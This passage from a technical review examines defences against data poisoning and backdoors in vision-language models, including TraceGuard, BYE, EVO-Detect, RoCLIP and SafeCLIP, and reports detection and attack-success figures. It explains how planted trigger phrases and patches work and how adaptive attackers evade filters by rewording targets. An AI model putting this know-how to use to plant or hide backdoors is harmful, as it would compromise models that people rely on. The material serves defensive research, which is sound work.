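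*TraceGuard* assumes that $|R|<\kappa$, so that the remainder alone could not make the attack succeed. The rest is algebra. The terms $\epsilon\,C(z)$ must add up to at least $\kappa-|R|$, and the largest of them is at least as big as the average, so

$$\max_{z\in Z}C(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|Z|}>0$$

If success requires raising $J$ by 0.5, the remainder is 0.1 and there are two shared patterns, then at least one pattern raises $J$ by 0.2 or more. With twenty patterns, at least one is still guaranteed to raise $J$, but the guaranteed minimum is only 0.02.

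Assuming that $R$ is small comes close to assuming that successful attacks depend on shared patterns, since $R$ includes every effect that no shared pattern explains. Adding up the contributions of separate examples is also risky. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studied how well such sums predict the effect of removing a group of training examples. The sums ranked groups surprisingly well even where the predicted values were far off, but the theory gave no reason to expect this in general. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that two near-duplicates have roughly the effect of one, while a sum counts both. Poisoned pairs with a common trigger and target are similar in this way. *Groups Don't Move as One* (October 2026) cites substantial gaps between such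 estimates and the results of actual retraining in neural networks.

To find out what makes $C(z)$ large, *TraceGuard* looks at gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in the model's parameters that would increase the loss on that example, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. In a single linear layer, the gradient of example $i$ is $g_i=\delta_i h_i^\top$, where $h_i$ is the layer's input and $\delta_i$ is the gradient at its output. The similarity of two gradients is then a product:

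$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

Two examples reinforce each other if the model represents them similarly and they push its output the same way. Let $p_z$ be the share of the poisoned pairs that carry $z$, and $\bar g_z$ their average gradient. To a first approximation,

$$C(z)=-p_z\,\langle\nabla J,\bar g_z\rangle$$

A large contribution therefore requires that enough of the poisoned pairs carry the same pattern and that the gradients don't cancel. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

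A defender can't calculate any of this without knowing which pairs are poisoned and having a trained model to take gradients from. TraceGuard instead uses pretrained image and text encoders to measure how often phrases recur and whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts. The derivation doesn't guarantee that these measurements separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, and the researchers call this step an "empirical prediction".

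Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. When they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct, the resulting model tended to label any image containing a hat as a cat. Their detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Like TraceGuard's, this assumption ties detection to the attack's success, so evading the detector should weaken the backdoor.

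### Six measurements

As before, $I_i$ and $T_i$ are the embeddings of the image and text in pair $i$. Let $N_x(i)$ be the $k$ pairs with the most similar images and $N_y(i)$ the $k$ pairs with the most similar texts, with $k=10$ in the experiments. Two features measure neighbour support, which is low when pairs that are close in one medium are far apart in the other:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle T_i,T_j\rangle,\qquad S_{y\to x}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_y(i)}\langle I_i,I_j\rangle$$

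The support gap compares these values with the similarity that made the pairs neighbours in the first place. If $\rho_x(i)$ is the average image similarity between $i$ and its image neighbours, and $\rho_y(i)$ the average text similarity between $i$ and its text neighbours, then

$$G_x(i)=\rho_x(i)-S_{x\to y}(i),\qquad G_y(i)=\rho_y(i)-S_{y\to x}(i),\qquad G(i)=\max(G_x(i),G_y(i))$$

Suppose an attacker has planted the phrase "blue lantern" in 30 otherwise accurate captions in a dataset of 1,000 pairs. One of these captions belongs to a photograph of a dog on a beach. With $k=2$, the pair's image neighbours are photographs of two other dogs, with image similarities of 0.85 and 0.75. Their captions have similarities of 0.50 and 0.60 to the poisoned one, so $S_{x\to y}=0.55$ and the gap on this side is $0.80-0.55=0.25$. The pair's text neighbours are two more captions with "blue lantern", with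 text similarities of 0.80 and 0.70, but their images show a train and a kitchen. These images have similarities of only 0.35 and 0.25 to the dog photograph, so $S_{y\to x}=0.30$ and the gap is $0.75-0.30=0.45$. The support gap is the larger value, 0.45.

Neighbour disagreement compares two routes through the dataset, one going to an image neighbour and then to a text neighbour, the other taking these steps in reverse. If the matrices $P_x$ and $P_y$ hold the probabilities of moving from each pair to its neighbours, the feature is

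$$D(i)=\lVert(P_xP_y)_{i,:}-(P_yP_x)_{i,:}\rVert_2$$

With one neighbour per pair, the first route from the beach photograph might lead to another dog, and the second, through the planted phrase, to a train. These are different pairs, so $D=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. If both routes ended at the same pair, $D$ would be 0.

The last two features are based on short phrases in the text. Phrase frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase. Erasure gain is the largest increase in $S_{x\to y}$ from deleting one phrase. If deleting "blue lantern" raises the support from 0.55 to 0.75, the gain is 0.20. Phrase frequency is less helpful in this example. The planted phrase occurs in 3% of captions, but if the caption also contains "on a beach", which occurs in 5%, the feature's value is 5% and doesn't reflect the planted phrase.

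The researchers tested the prediction on the five disguised attacks by making weaker versions with the same number of poisoned pairs. As the attacks strengthened from success rates of 8–10% to full strength, the poisoned pairs moved further from the clean ones on several features. Some features moved in the wrong direction. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the best single feature caught every poisoned pair in one attack but only 28% in another, and the best feature differed between attacks. On one attack, a simple measure of image density, which is irrelevant under the theory, caught 75% of the poisoned pairs.

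Comparing the features directly with gradients gave mixed support for the theory. In one attack on CLIP, the correlation between a feature and the estimated influence of each pair reached 0.76. In the Text-Guided Backdoor, which targets an image-search model and uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger, no correlation exceeded 0.26. Yet removing the pairs that TraceGuard selected suppressed that attack almost as well as removing all the poison. The features can evidently help detect poison for reasons that the influence estimate doesn't capture.

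### Ranking by agreement

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each to a percentile and combines them into five rankings. One ranking combines the two neighbour-support scores. Two pair the erasure gain with phrase frequency or with the support gap, and keep the higher percentile. Another uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the last takes the highest percentile on any feature. For each pair, TraceGuard counts the rankings that put it in their top tenth:

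$$a_i=\sum_{v=1}^{5}\mathbf 1[r_v(i)\ge0.9]$$

Here $r_v(i)$ is the pair's percentile in ranking $v$. TraceGuard picks the ranking whose top pairs most often do well in the others too, and then decides how far down that ranking to cut. The contrast $c(S)$ of a set $S$ is the average of $a_i$ inside the set minus the average outside it. If $S_p$ is the top fraction $p$ of the ranking, TraceGuard chooses

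$$p^*=\arg\max_{p:\,c(S_p)\ge1}\;p\,\big(c(S_p)-2\big)$$

from eleven fractions between 1% and 70%. The factor $p$ favours larger sets and the subtracted 2 penalises sets with too little contrast. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the average count over the whole dataset is about 0.5, since each of the five rankings has a top tenth. The calculation might go like this:

| Fraction $p$ | Average $a_i$ inside | Average $a_i$ outside | Contrast | $p(c-2)$ |
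|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0 | 0.41 | 4.59 | 0.052 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.29 | 4.21 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |

TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 5%, or 50 pairs. It then looks for phrases that are frequent in this set but rare in the whole dataset. If 22 of the 50 contain "blue lantern", it replaces the set with all 30 pairs that contain the phrase, which drops 28 clean pairs and adds eight lower-ranked poisoned ones. When it finds no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in feature values near the top of a ranking and cuts there. If several replacement sets qualify, it removes only the one with the highest contrast from the data.

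On MP-Nav, an attack that makes a generative model confuse two concepts, this refinement raised recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean data removed from 20.1% to 4.4%. The whole procedure takes half an hour to an hour on about 100,000 pairs. However, TraceGuard always removes some data, even from a clean dataset. If no cut has enough contrast, it removes the smallest fraction, 1%.

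### Nineteen attacks

*TraceGuard* compares the method with three other filters on 19 attack configurations, which cover backdoors and targeted poisoning, contrastive and generative models, and datasets of about 500 to 590,000 pairs. The attacks on CLIP include *BadCLIP++* (2026) and *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025). *BadCLIP++* reports almost perfect success against nineteen defences with 0.3% of the data poisoned. *ToxicTextCLIP* attacks through the captions, and its targeted poisoning succeeded 95.8% of the time on CC3M.

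The table gives recall, followed by the share of clean pairs removed (both in %). VDC queries a multimodal model about each picture, and the local-outlier detector looks for isolated images.

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Local outliers | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch trigger, CLIP | 97.4 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 31.0 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 100 / 4.5 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / 4.9 | 89.7 / 31.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 100 / 4.7 |
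| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 31.1 | 0 / 0 | 91.3 / 4.1 |
| Shadowcast: plausible pairs that confuse two concepts | 0 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 23.4 | 50.0 / 5.0 | 100 / 7.4 |
| TrojVLM: a phrase added to accurate text | 6.6 / 3.5 | 18.4 / 20.1 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 100 / 0 |
| BadMLLM: attacker's content added to answers | 6.5 / 4.4 | 11.6 / 7.8 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 99.5 / 16.2 |
| CBV: clean-label poison for a generative model | 7.6 / 4.9 | 8.0 / 10.6 | 12.8 / 4.9 | 90.0 / 5.8 |
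| Mean of all 19 | 36.5 / 4.6 | 46.9 / 23.0 | 7.4 / 3.8 | 98.4 / 5.4 |

The CLIP score does as well as TraceGuard on the plain patch trigger, where the captions are false. TraceGuard does better on pairs that look plausible. On eight of the nine attacks against generative models, the CLIP score caught at most 13% of the poison, while TraceGuard caught at least 90%.

The figures for the local-outlier detector are harder to trust. It flagged no pairs, clean or poisoned, on three attacks, possibly because its threshold was badly set. Chen and colleagues ran the same detector on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, and it could catch all the poison in nine attacks while flagging an average of 7.9% of the clean pairs. The detector relies on a model that has learned the backdoor, and a model trained on the 100,000-pair samples that *TraceGuard* used for CLIP may not have learned it well enough.

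After retraining on data filtered by TraceGuard, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Two of those 17 attacks had hardly worked before filtering, with success rates of 0.02% and 4.4%, so TraceGuard brought 15 of the 17 working attacks down to 10% or less. Training on less data does not by itself explain the improvement. BadCLIP++ succeeded 88.7% of the time without filtering, 88.8% after removing as many pairs at random as TraceGuard removed, and 4.2% after TraceGuard's own selection.

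Filtering sometimes hurt ordinary performance, which fell by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav. Performance fell at least as far when the researchers removed only the poisoned pairs, so wrongly removing clean pairs was not the main cause.

### When a few missed pairs are enough

TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering, slightly more than the 93.1% without it. In a separate run, the researchers kept all the clean data and removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had found, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. When they also removed the poisoned pairs it had missed, the success rate fell to 1.6%.

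The percentages are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would mean the attack survived on the 78 that TraceGuard missed. Bansal and colleagues planted a different backdoor in CLIP with a similar number, 75. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor text models at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. If vision-language models behave the same way, the number of poisoned pairs left in the data is a better guide to safety than the percentage removed, and removing 91% of a large poison set may not stop the attack.

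TokenSwap, which makes captioning models confuse the relations between objects, also remained partly effective. TraceGuard caught 92.1% of its poison, but the attack still succeeded 39.2% of the time. In a second experiment, the attack succeeded only 6.3% of the time, so the result of a single training run can be misleading when some poison remains.

### Where TraceGuard fails to find the poison

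If the argument about shared influence is right, hiding from TraceGuard should weaken an attack. The researchers tested this with adaptive attacks by someone who knows the method, and the results fit the prediction. TraceGuard still caught every poisoned BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav pair when the attacker reworded the target text in up to eight ways. Altering the images and the text together reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1% in one test, but it also reduced the attack's success without any defence from 87% to 8%.

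The Text-Guided Backdoor does not fit this pattern. Two alternative wordings cut recall from 100% to 12.7%. Without filtering, the reworded attack succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the original wording. After filtering, it succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original. Results varied widely between training runs, so the apparent gain in strength means little, but there is no sign that hiding the poison weakened this attack.

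TraceGuard failed more severely at some other poisoning rates. At each of the four rates tested between zero and 5%, it caught none of the BadCLIP++ poison and removed 10% of the dataset, all of it clean. The low rates can't fully explain this, because TraceGuard caught all the poison in the main comparison, where the figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. The results presumably differ because of which clean and poisoned pairs ended up in each sample. Higher rates didn't always make poison easier to catch. For an attack that uses a visual concept as its trigger, recall was 100% with 10% of the data poisoned but 3.4% with 20%.

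A dataset may also contain poison from more than one attacker. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with four attacks mixed in, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from three of them and less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison. In a mixture of only BadCLIP++ and the patch trigger, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison and 4.7% of the patch-trigger poison. Such misses are foreseeable because TraceGuard removes only one suspicious set.

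The choice of encoder matters even more. The mean recall of 98.4% comes from one version of CLIP, and the researchers repeated the tests with four other encoders at the same settings. Averaged over the 19 attacks, recall was 67% and 72% with two other versions of CLIP, 63% with one from the OpenCLIP project and 28% with SigLIP, a related model. For BadCLIP++, recall was 100% with one encoder and 1% with another. A defender wouldn't know in advance which encoder suits the poison in the data, so 98.4% is probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar attack.

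TraceGuard also removes data from datasets that contain no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of each of three clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. It removed 5% of CC3M on its own but 41% of the CC3M pairs in the mixture, where it removed only about 6% of the pairs from one of the other sources. Whether TraceGuard flags a pair therefore depends heavily on what else is in the dataset. Agreement between features doesn't solve the problem, since TraceGuard removed 43% of the clean CC3M pairs that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of the six features.

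### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a defender filters a million pairs, of which 1,000 are poisoned. At the mean rates from the 19 configurations, TraceGuard removes 984 of the poisoned pairs and about 54,000 of the 999,000 clean ones. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of removed pairs that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{\epsilon r}{\epsilon r+(1-\epsilon)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.984}{0.001\times0.984+0.999\times0.054}\approx1.8\%$$

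When 0.1% of the data is poisoned, fewer than 2% of the pairs TraceGuard flags are actually poisoned. That share is 0.8% for the CLIP score and 0.2% for VDC, so TraceGuard's flags are more informative, but still far too weak to establish that any single pair is poisoned. With the same detection and false-positive rates, TraceGuard's share would be 16% if 1% of the data were poisoned and 67% if 10% were.

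Filtering could still be worthwhile. It reduces the poisoned share from one pair in 1,000 to one in 59,000, leaving 16 poisoned pairs among some 945,000. Sixteen is well below the numbers that have been enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP. At the 91.3% recall that TraceGuard achieved on ToxicTextCLIP, however, 87 poisoned pairs would remain, which might be enough to plant one.

These averages may not hold at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, because they come from attacks at the rates used in the original papers, some of which are much higher. If the result for BadCLIP++ at low rates carried over to this example, TraceGuard would remove 100,000 clean pairs and none of the 1,000 poisoned ones.

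A TraceGuard flag is evidence that a pair relates unusually to the rest of the dataset. At the mean rates, a flag makes the odds of poisoning about 18 times higher, but they remain low when poison is rare. TraceGuard also flags pairs in clean data, so a flag isn't evidence that the dataset has been attacked. But a pattern that nobody planted can still create a backdoor, as the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M did, so a defender can reasonably discard flagged pairs without knowing who made them or why, as long as the removals don't fall too heavily on one source. Accusing a contributor of poisoning the data would require other evidence, and *TraceGuard* warns against treating removal as proof of malice.

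## Training on data that may still be poisoned

Filters such as TraceGuard run before training and can miss enough poisoned examples for an attack to succeed. A defender who also controls the training has two options. Diagnostic training means fine-tuning on the suspect data, finding the examples that the model processes abnormally, and training again without them. Preventive training means changing the training procedure so that the model doesn't learn to link the trigger to the target, even if poisoned pairs remain in the data.

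### Finding poison by where the model attends

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a diagnostic method for generative models. BYE uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Some of those tokens represent patches of the image. With an ordinary picture, a backdoored model spread its attention over the relevant objects. When the picture contained a small black square as a trigger, some layers concentrated their attention on the square.

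BYE first fine-tunes the model on all the suspect data. It then runs every training example through the model and records the attention from the start of the answer to the $T$ image tokens, averaged over the parallel attention heads in each layer. If $A_t^{(l)}$ is the share that image token $t$ receives in layer $l$, the entropy

$$H^{(l)}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t^{(l)}\log A_t^{(l)}$$

measures how widely the attention is spread. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, so perfectly even attention gives $H=\ln 576\approx6.4$. If one token receives 90% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, $H$ is about 1.0.

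Only some layers react to the trigger. To find them, BYE fits two bell curves to each layer's entropies and calculates how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{BSI}^{(l)}=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the curves and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. BYE keeps the layers where this index is at least 2. For example, it would keep a layer with means of 5.5 and 3.9 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, because the index is 2.5. If the means were 5.4 and 4.9 with the same standard deviations, the index would be 0.8 and BYE would drop the layer. BYE then averages each example's entropy over the remaining layers, fits two curves to these averages, removes the examples in the lower cluster and fine-tunes again on the rest. The method needs no clean reference data.

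Rong and colleagues tested BYE on two models and four datasets, with the black square on 10% of the training images and "Backdoor Attack!" as the target. The datasets were ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about diagrams), RSVQA (questions about satellite images) and Flickr30k (photographs with captions). The table gives percentages, except for clean performance on Flickr30k, which is measured by CIDEr, a caption score. Precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned.

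| Model and dataset | Recall | Precision | ASR before → after | Clean performance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 → 0.05 | 91.7 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 86.4 | 99.9 | 87.9 → 0.0 | 80.5 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 80.3 | 95.8 | 82.8 → 1.4 | 71.0 → 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 → 0.0 | 72.0 → 72.8 |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 97.9 | 92.4 | 97.1 → 9.0 | 91.5 → 92.1 |
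| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 91.0 | 98.9 | 92.1 → 6.9 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 82.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 → 12.4 | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.8 → 7.2 | 65.2 → 66.1 |

On Flickr30k, BYE missed about 197 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 almost disappeared. This fits the result in *BackdoorVLM* that 200 examples with an image patch had almost no effect on the same model. A filter for patch triggers in generative models can therefore miss some poisoned examples and still prevent a working backdoor. If the trigger were a word instead, 200 missed examples could be enough for the backdoor to work. The InternVL2.5 results are harder to explain. BYE missed only about two poisoned examples in RSVQA, but 7.2% of triggered images still produced the target.

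BYE assumes that the trigger concentrates the model's attention on a small part of the image. Spreading several patches over the image reduced precision to 78.8% and recall to 88.6%, but the ASR after retraining was still only 1.2%. A trigger word might not affect attention within the image. BYE also assumes there is enough poison to form a separate cluster. The tests at 10% poisoning don't show that this holds at lower rates.

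Clean examples can violate the assumption too. If a question asks for the number on a small road sign, the model should focus on the sign, so the example may look poisoned. The threshold of 2 offers some protection, since BYE cannot identify examples to remove if no layer reaches it. But Rong and colleagues chose that value by comparing detection scores on data where they knew which examples were poisoned. Precision and recall were still above 90% with a threshold of 1, but with a threshold of 3, no layer qualified and BYE could not detect the poison.

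### Adding signals from the output

*TCAP* (2026) extended the use of attention by examining how the model divides it among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. EVO-Detect, introduced in *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tracks the model's output as well as its attention over the first five tokens of the answer. It is meant to find triggers in the image, the text, or a combination of the two.

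For attention, EVO-Detect uses the model's last layer. If $A_{t,h,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to input token $j$ when producing output token $t$, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of image tokens, the average share going to the image is

$$a_t=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}A_{t,h,j}}{\sum_jA_{t,h,j}}$$

where $H$ is now the number of heads. EVO-Detect also records the entropy of the attention and how much the attention pattern changes from one token to the next.

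For the output, EVO-Detect compares the model's probabilities for the next token under three conditions: with the full input ($p_t^{\text{full}}$), with only the text ($p_t^{\text{txt}}$) and with only the image ($p_t^{\text{img}}$). It measures the differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge:

$$\ell_t^{\text{txt}}=\mathrm{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},p_t^{\text{txt}}),\qquad \ell_t^{\text{img}}=\mathrm{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},p_t^{\text{img}}),\qquad g_t=\ell_t^{\text{img}}-\ell_t^{\text{txt}}$$

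Suppose the trigger is a patch in the image. The model still starts to write the target when the text is removed, so $\ell_t^{\text{img}}$ might be 0.05, but it no longer does so when the image is removed, so $\ell_t^{\text{txt}}$ might be 0.80. The gap $g_t$ is then −0.75. For an ordinary question that depends on both inputs, the distances might be 0.35 and 0.45, which gives a gap of −0.10. A trigger word would push the gap in the positive direction.

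A combined trigger needs another measure, because removing either half stops the attack and the two large distances cancel in $g_t$. EVO-Detect can therefore add

$$i_t=\ell_t^{\text{txt}}+\ell_t^{\text{img}}-\mathrm{JS}(p_t^{\text{txt}},p_t^{\text{img}})$$

If both distances are 0.80 but the two incomplete inputs give outputs only 0.30 apart, $i_t$ is 1.30. For the ordinary question, where those outputs are 0.40 apart, $i_t$ would be 0.40.

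The defender supplies 64 examples believed to be clean. For each measurement $\phi$, EVO-Detect takes the median $\bar\phi_t$ of these examples at every step and calculates how far the suspect example $x$ departs from it:

$$d_\phi(x)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}|\phi_t(x)-\bar\phi_t|$$

Some harmless examples are also unusual, so the method uses a second set of controls, such as images with innocent visual noise. For each abnormality measure $m_k$, let $c_k$ be the value that 90% of the controls fall below. When $c_k$ is positive and not close to zero, dividing the measure by it gives a ratio $r_k=m_k(x)/c_k$, which contributes

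$$\min\{\kappa,\ \max\{0,\ r_k-\gamma\}\}$$

to a weighted average. The constant $\gamma\ge1$ sets a safety margin, and $\kappa$ stops one measure from dominating. EVO-Detect removes an example if its average exceeds the 90th percentile of the controls' own averages.

Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, using ScienceQA, IconQA, Flickr30k and COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. The table shows the average ASR (%) after filtering and retraining, and the last column shows average clean performance.

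| Filter | Image triggers | Text triggers | Combined triggers | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

On ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, EVO-Detect's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.3% for a trigger phrase and 77.2% for a trigger based on sentence structure, compared with 42.0% and 35.9% for BYE. The attacks still succeeded 16% and 17% of the time after EVO-Detect's filtering, so some of its results are weaker than its averages suggest.

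BYE's poor results on text triggers are expected given its assumption, but its results on patches conflict with the original tests. On ScienceQA with InternVL2.5, Rong and colleagues reported that BYE reduced the ASR to 9.0%, while Huang and colleagues found that it left the ASR at 83.5% and reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 55.6%. BYE may be sensitive to the training settings or the exact trigger. The ScienceQA test sets in the newer work may also have been small, since many of the scores for rival methods are 88.9%, 55.6% or 44.4%, which are 8/9, 5/9 and 4/9 as rounded percentages. The comparison is good evidence that BYE can fail, but it doesn't show how often.

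The experiments support using several kinds of evidence. In one comparison, five steps of attention alone gave an average F1 of 42.3%, and output alone gave 41.4%. Together they reached 68.2%, and adding the controls raised this to 88.9%. When the full method used only the first output token, as BYE does with attention, its F1 scores were below 25%.

EVO-Detect doesn't need attention to collapse onto one spot, but it does assume that the backdoor changes the attention or the output within the first few tokens, and that the defender has mostly clean reference examples. When an attack with a combined trigger delayed its target by seven tokens, the attack success rate after filtering was 43.3%. Extending the window from five tokens to twelve reduced it to 3.3%, but a target phrase at the end of a long caption could still fall outside the longer window. Detection withstood some poisoning of the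 reference set but became much worse when about 10% of the set was poisoned.

A question that the model can answer from the text alone could also look like a trigger-word attack, because removing the image hardly changes the output. The controls reduce these false alarms only if they include similar questions. The analysis takes about four seconds per example, or 11 hours for 10,000 examples on a single processor, which is roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP. Both diagnostic methods also require the defender to fine-tune twice.

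### Keeping poisoned captions away from their images

Preventive training for vision-language models began with CLIP. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* presents RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions about 2% the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the caption in the pool that is most similar to the image. A deer picture poisoned with a caption about trucks will probably receive a caption about deer or something unrelated. The other passes use the original pairs, with random changes to the images and words.

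On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to zero and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%. Much of the protection against the backdoor may come from the random changes. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, these changes alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%.

SafeCLIP, which the same researchers proposed in *Better Safe than Sorry*, decides which pairs are safe to match. It first trains the image and text networks separately for five passes, so that similar images cluster together and similar texts do too. One cautious pass with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, then links the two without giving the poison much influence. SafeCLIP puts the pairs with the highest image-text similarity in a safe set and trains with

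$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})+\mathcal L_{\text{unimodal}}(D_{\text{risky}})$$

The model therefore learns from the images and captions in the risky set, but doesn't learn to match the images with their captions. The safe set starts with 7% to 18% of the data, depending on the dataset, and grows by one percentage point after each pass. On CC3M, SafeCLIP cut the ASR of four backdoors from 58–100% to at most 0.3%.

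Both methods look weaker in later work. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that its attacks through captions get past RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP's developers could not separate most of the poison when it made up 0.5% of the data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCLIP also puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky set at that rate. The paper's alternative finds new captions by comparing parts of an image with individual words, with a reported ASR of zero in most cases.

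### Penalising answers that stay the same

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies preventive training to generative models. The method makes a second version of each training image by masking a random patch, shuffling it or replacing it with noise. The patch covers 1% to 5% of the image, and the instruction stays the same. The researchers expect an ordinary caption to vary slightly between the two versions, while a backdoored model repeats the target. The method adds three terms to the usual training loss.

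The patch loss compares the model's internal features $\phi$ for the original input $x_b$ and the altered input $\tilde x_b$, averaged over a batch of $B$ examples:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert\phi(x_b)-\phi(\tilde x_b)\rVert_2^2$$

Reducing this loss makes the features less dependent on any small part of the image, including a trigger. The cross-view loss compares the probabilities for each output token, $p_{b,t}$ and $\tilde p_{b,t}$, over the set $\Omega$ of all answer tokens in the batch:

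$$\mathcal L_{\text{cv-dis}}=\frac1{|\Omega|}\sum_{(b,t)\in\Omega}\cos(p_{b,t},\tilde p_{b,t})$$

Training reduces this similarity and so pushes the two outputs apart. To keep the model from doing this by making extreme predictions, an entropy loss penalises excessive certainty:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}=\frac1{|\Omega|}\sum_{(b,t)\in\Omega}\max(0,H_0-H_{b,t})$$

Here $H_{b,t}$ is the entropy of the token probabilities and $H_0$ is a chosen minimum. If $H_0=0.5$, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06 and incurs a penalty of 0.44. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61 and incur none. The complete objective is

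$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{cv-dis}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}$$

where the weights $\lambda$ set the strength of each term.

The explanation for the cross-view loss is doubtful. Fang and colleagues argue that backdoored examples receive an especially strong training signal because their two outputs are almost identical. But cosine similarity peaks when two distributions are identical, so its gradient there is zero. The loss also affects clean examples, since hiding a small part of a picture seldom changes the next word of a good caption. The patch loss makes the features more similar, while the cross-view loss makes the outputs less similar. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the combination helps.

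Fang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned, then tested them on photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. An attack succeeded if the model's caption contained the word "banana". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) on COCO.

| Trigger | OpenFlamingo, no defence | OpenFlamingo, defended | Otter, defended | BLIP-2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
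| Patch | 98.9 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 98.5 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9 | 38.7 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Slight warping | 96.7 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 46.2 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 98.1 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 30.6 |
| Image and text combined | 98.9 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 |

The defence weakened every attack, but a quarter to three fifths of the triggered inputs still produced the target. On Flickr30k the range was 32% to 61%. An ablation on COCO added the losses one at a time against the patch attack. The patch loss alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.1% to 65.6%, adding the cross-view loss reduced it to 53.7%, and adding the entropy loss reduced it to 48.7%. No version used the altered images without the extra losses, which is an important omission given how much random changes helped RoCLIP.

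For the patch attack on Flickr30k, Fang and colleagues also compared their method with older defences, including Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate, and STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is disturbed. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words, and CIDEr gives extra weight to distinctive runs.

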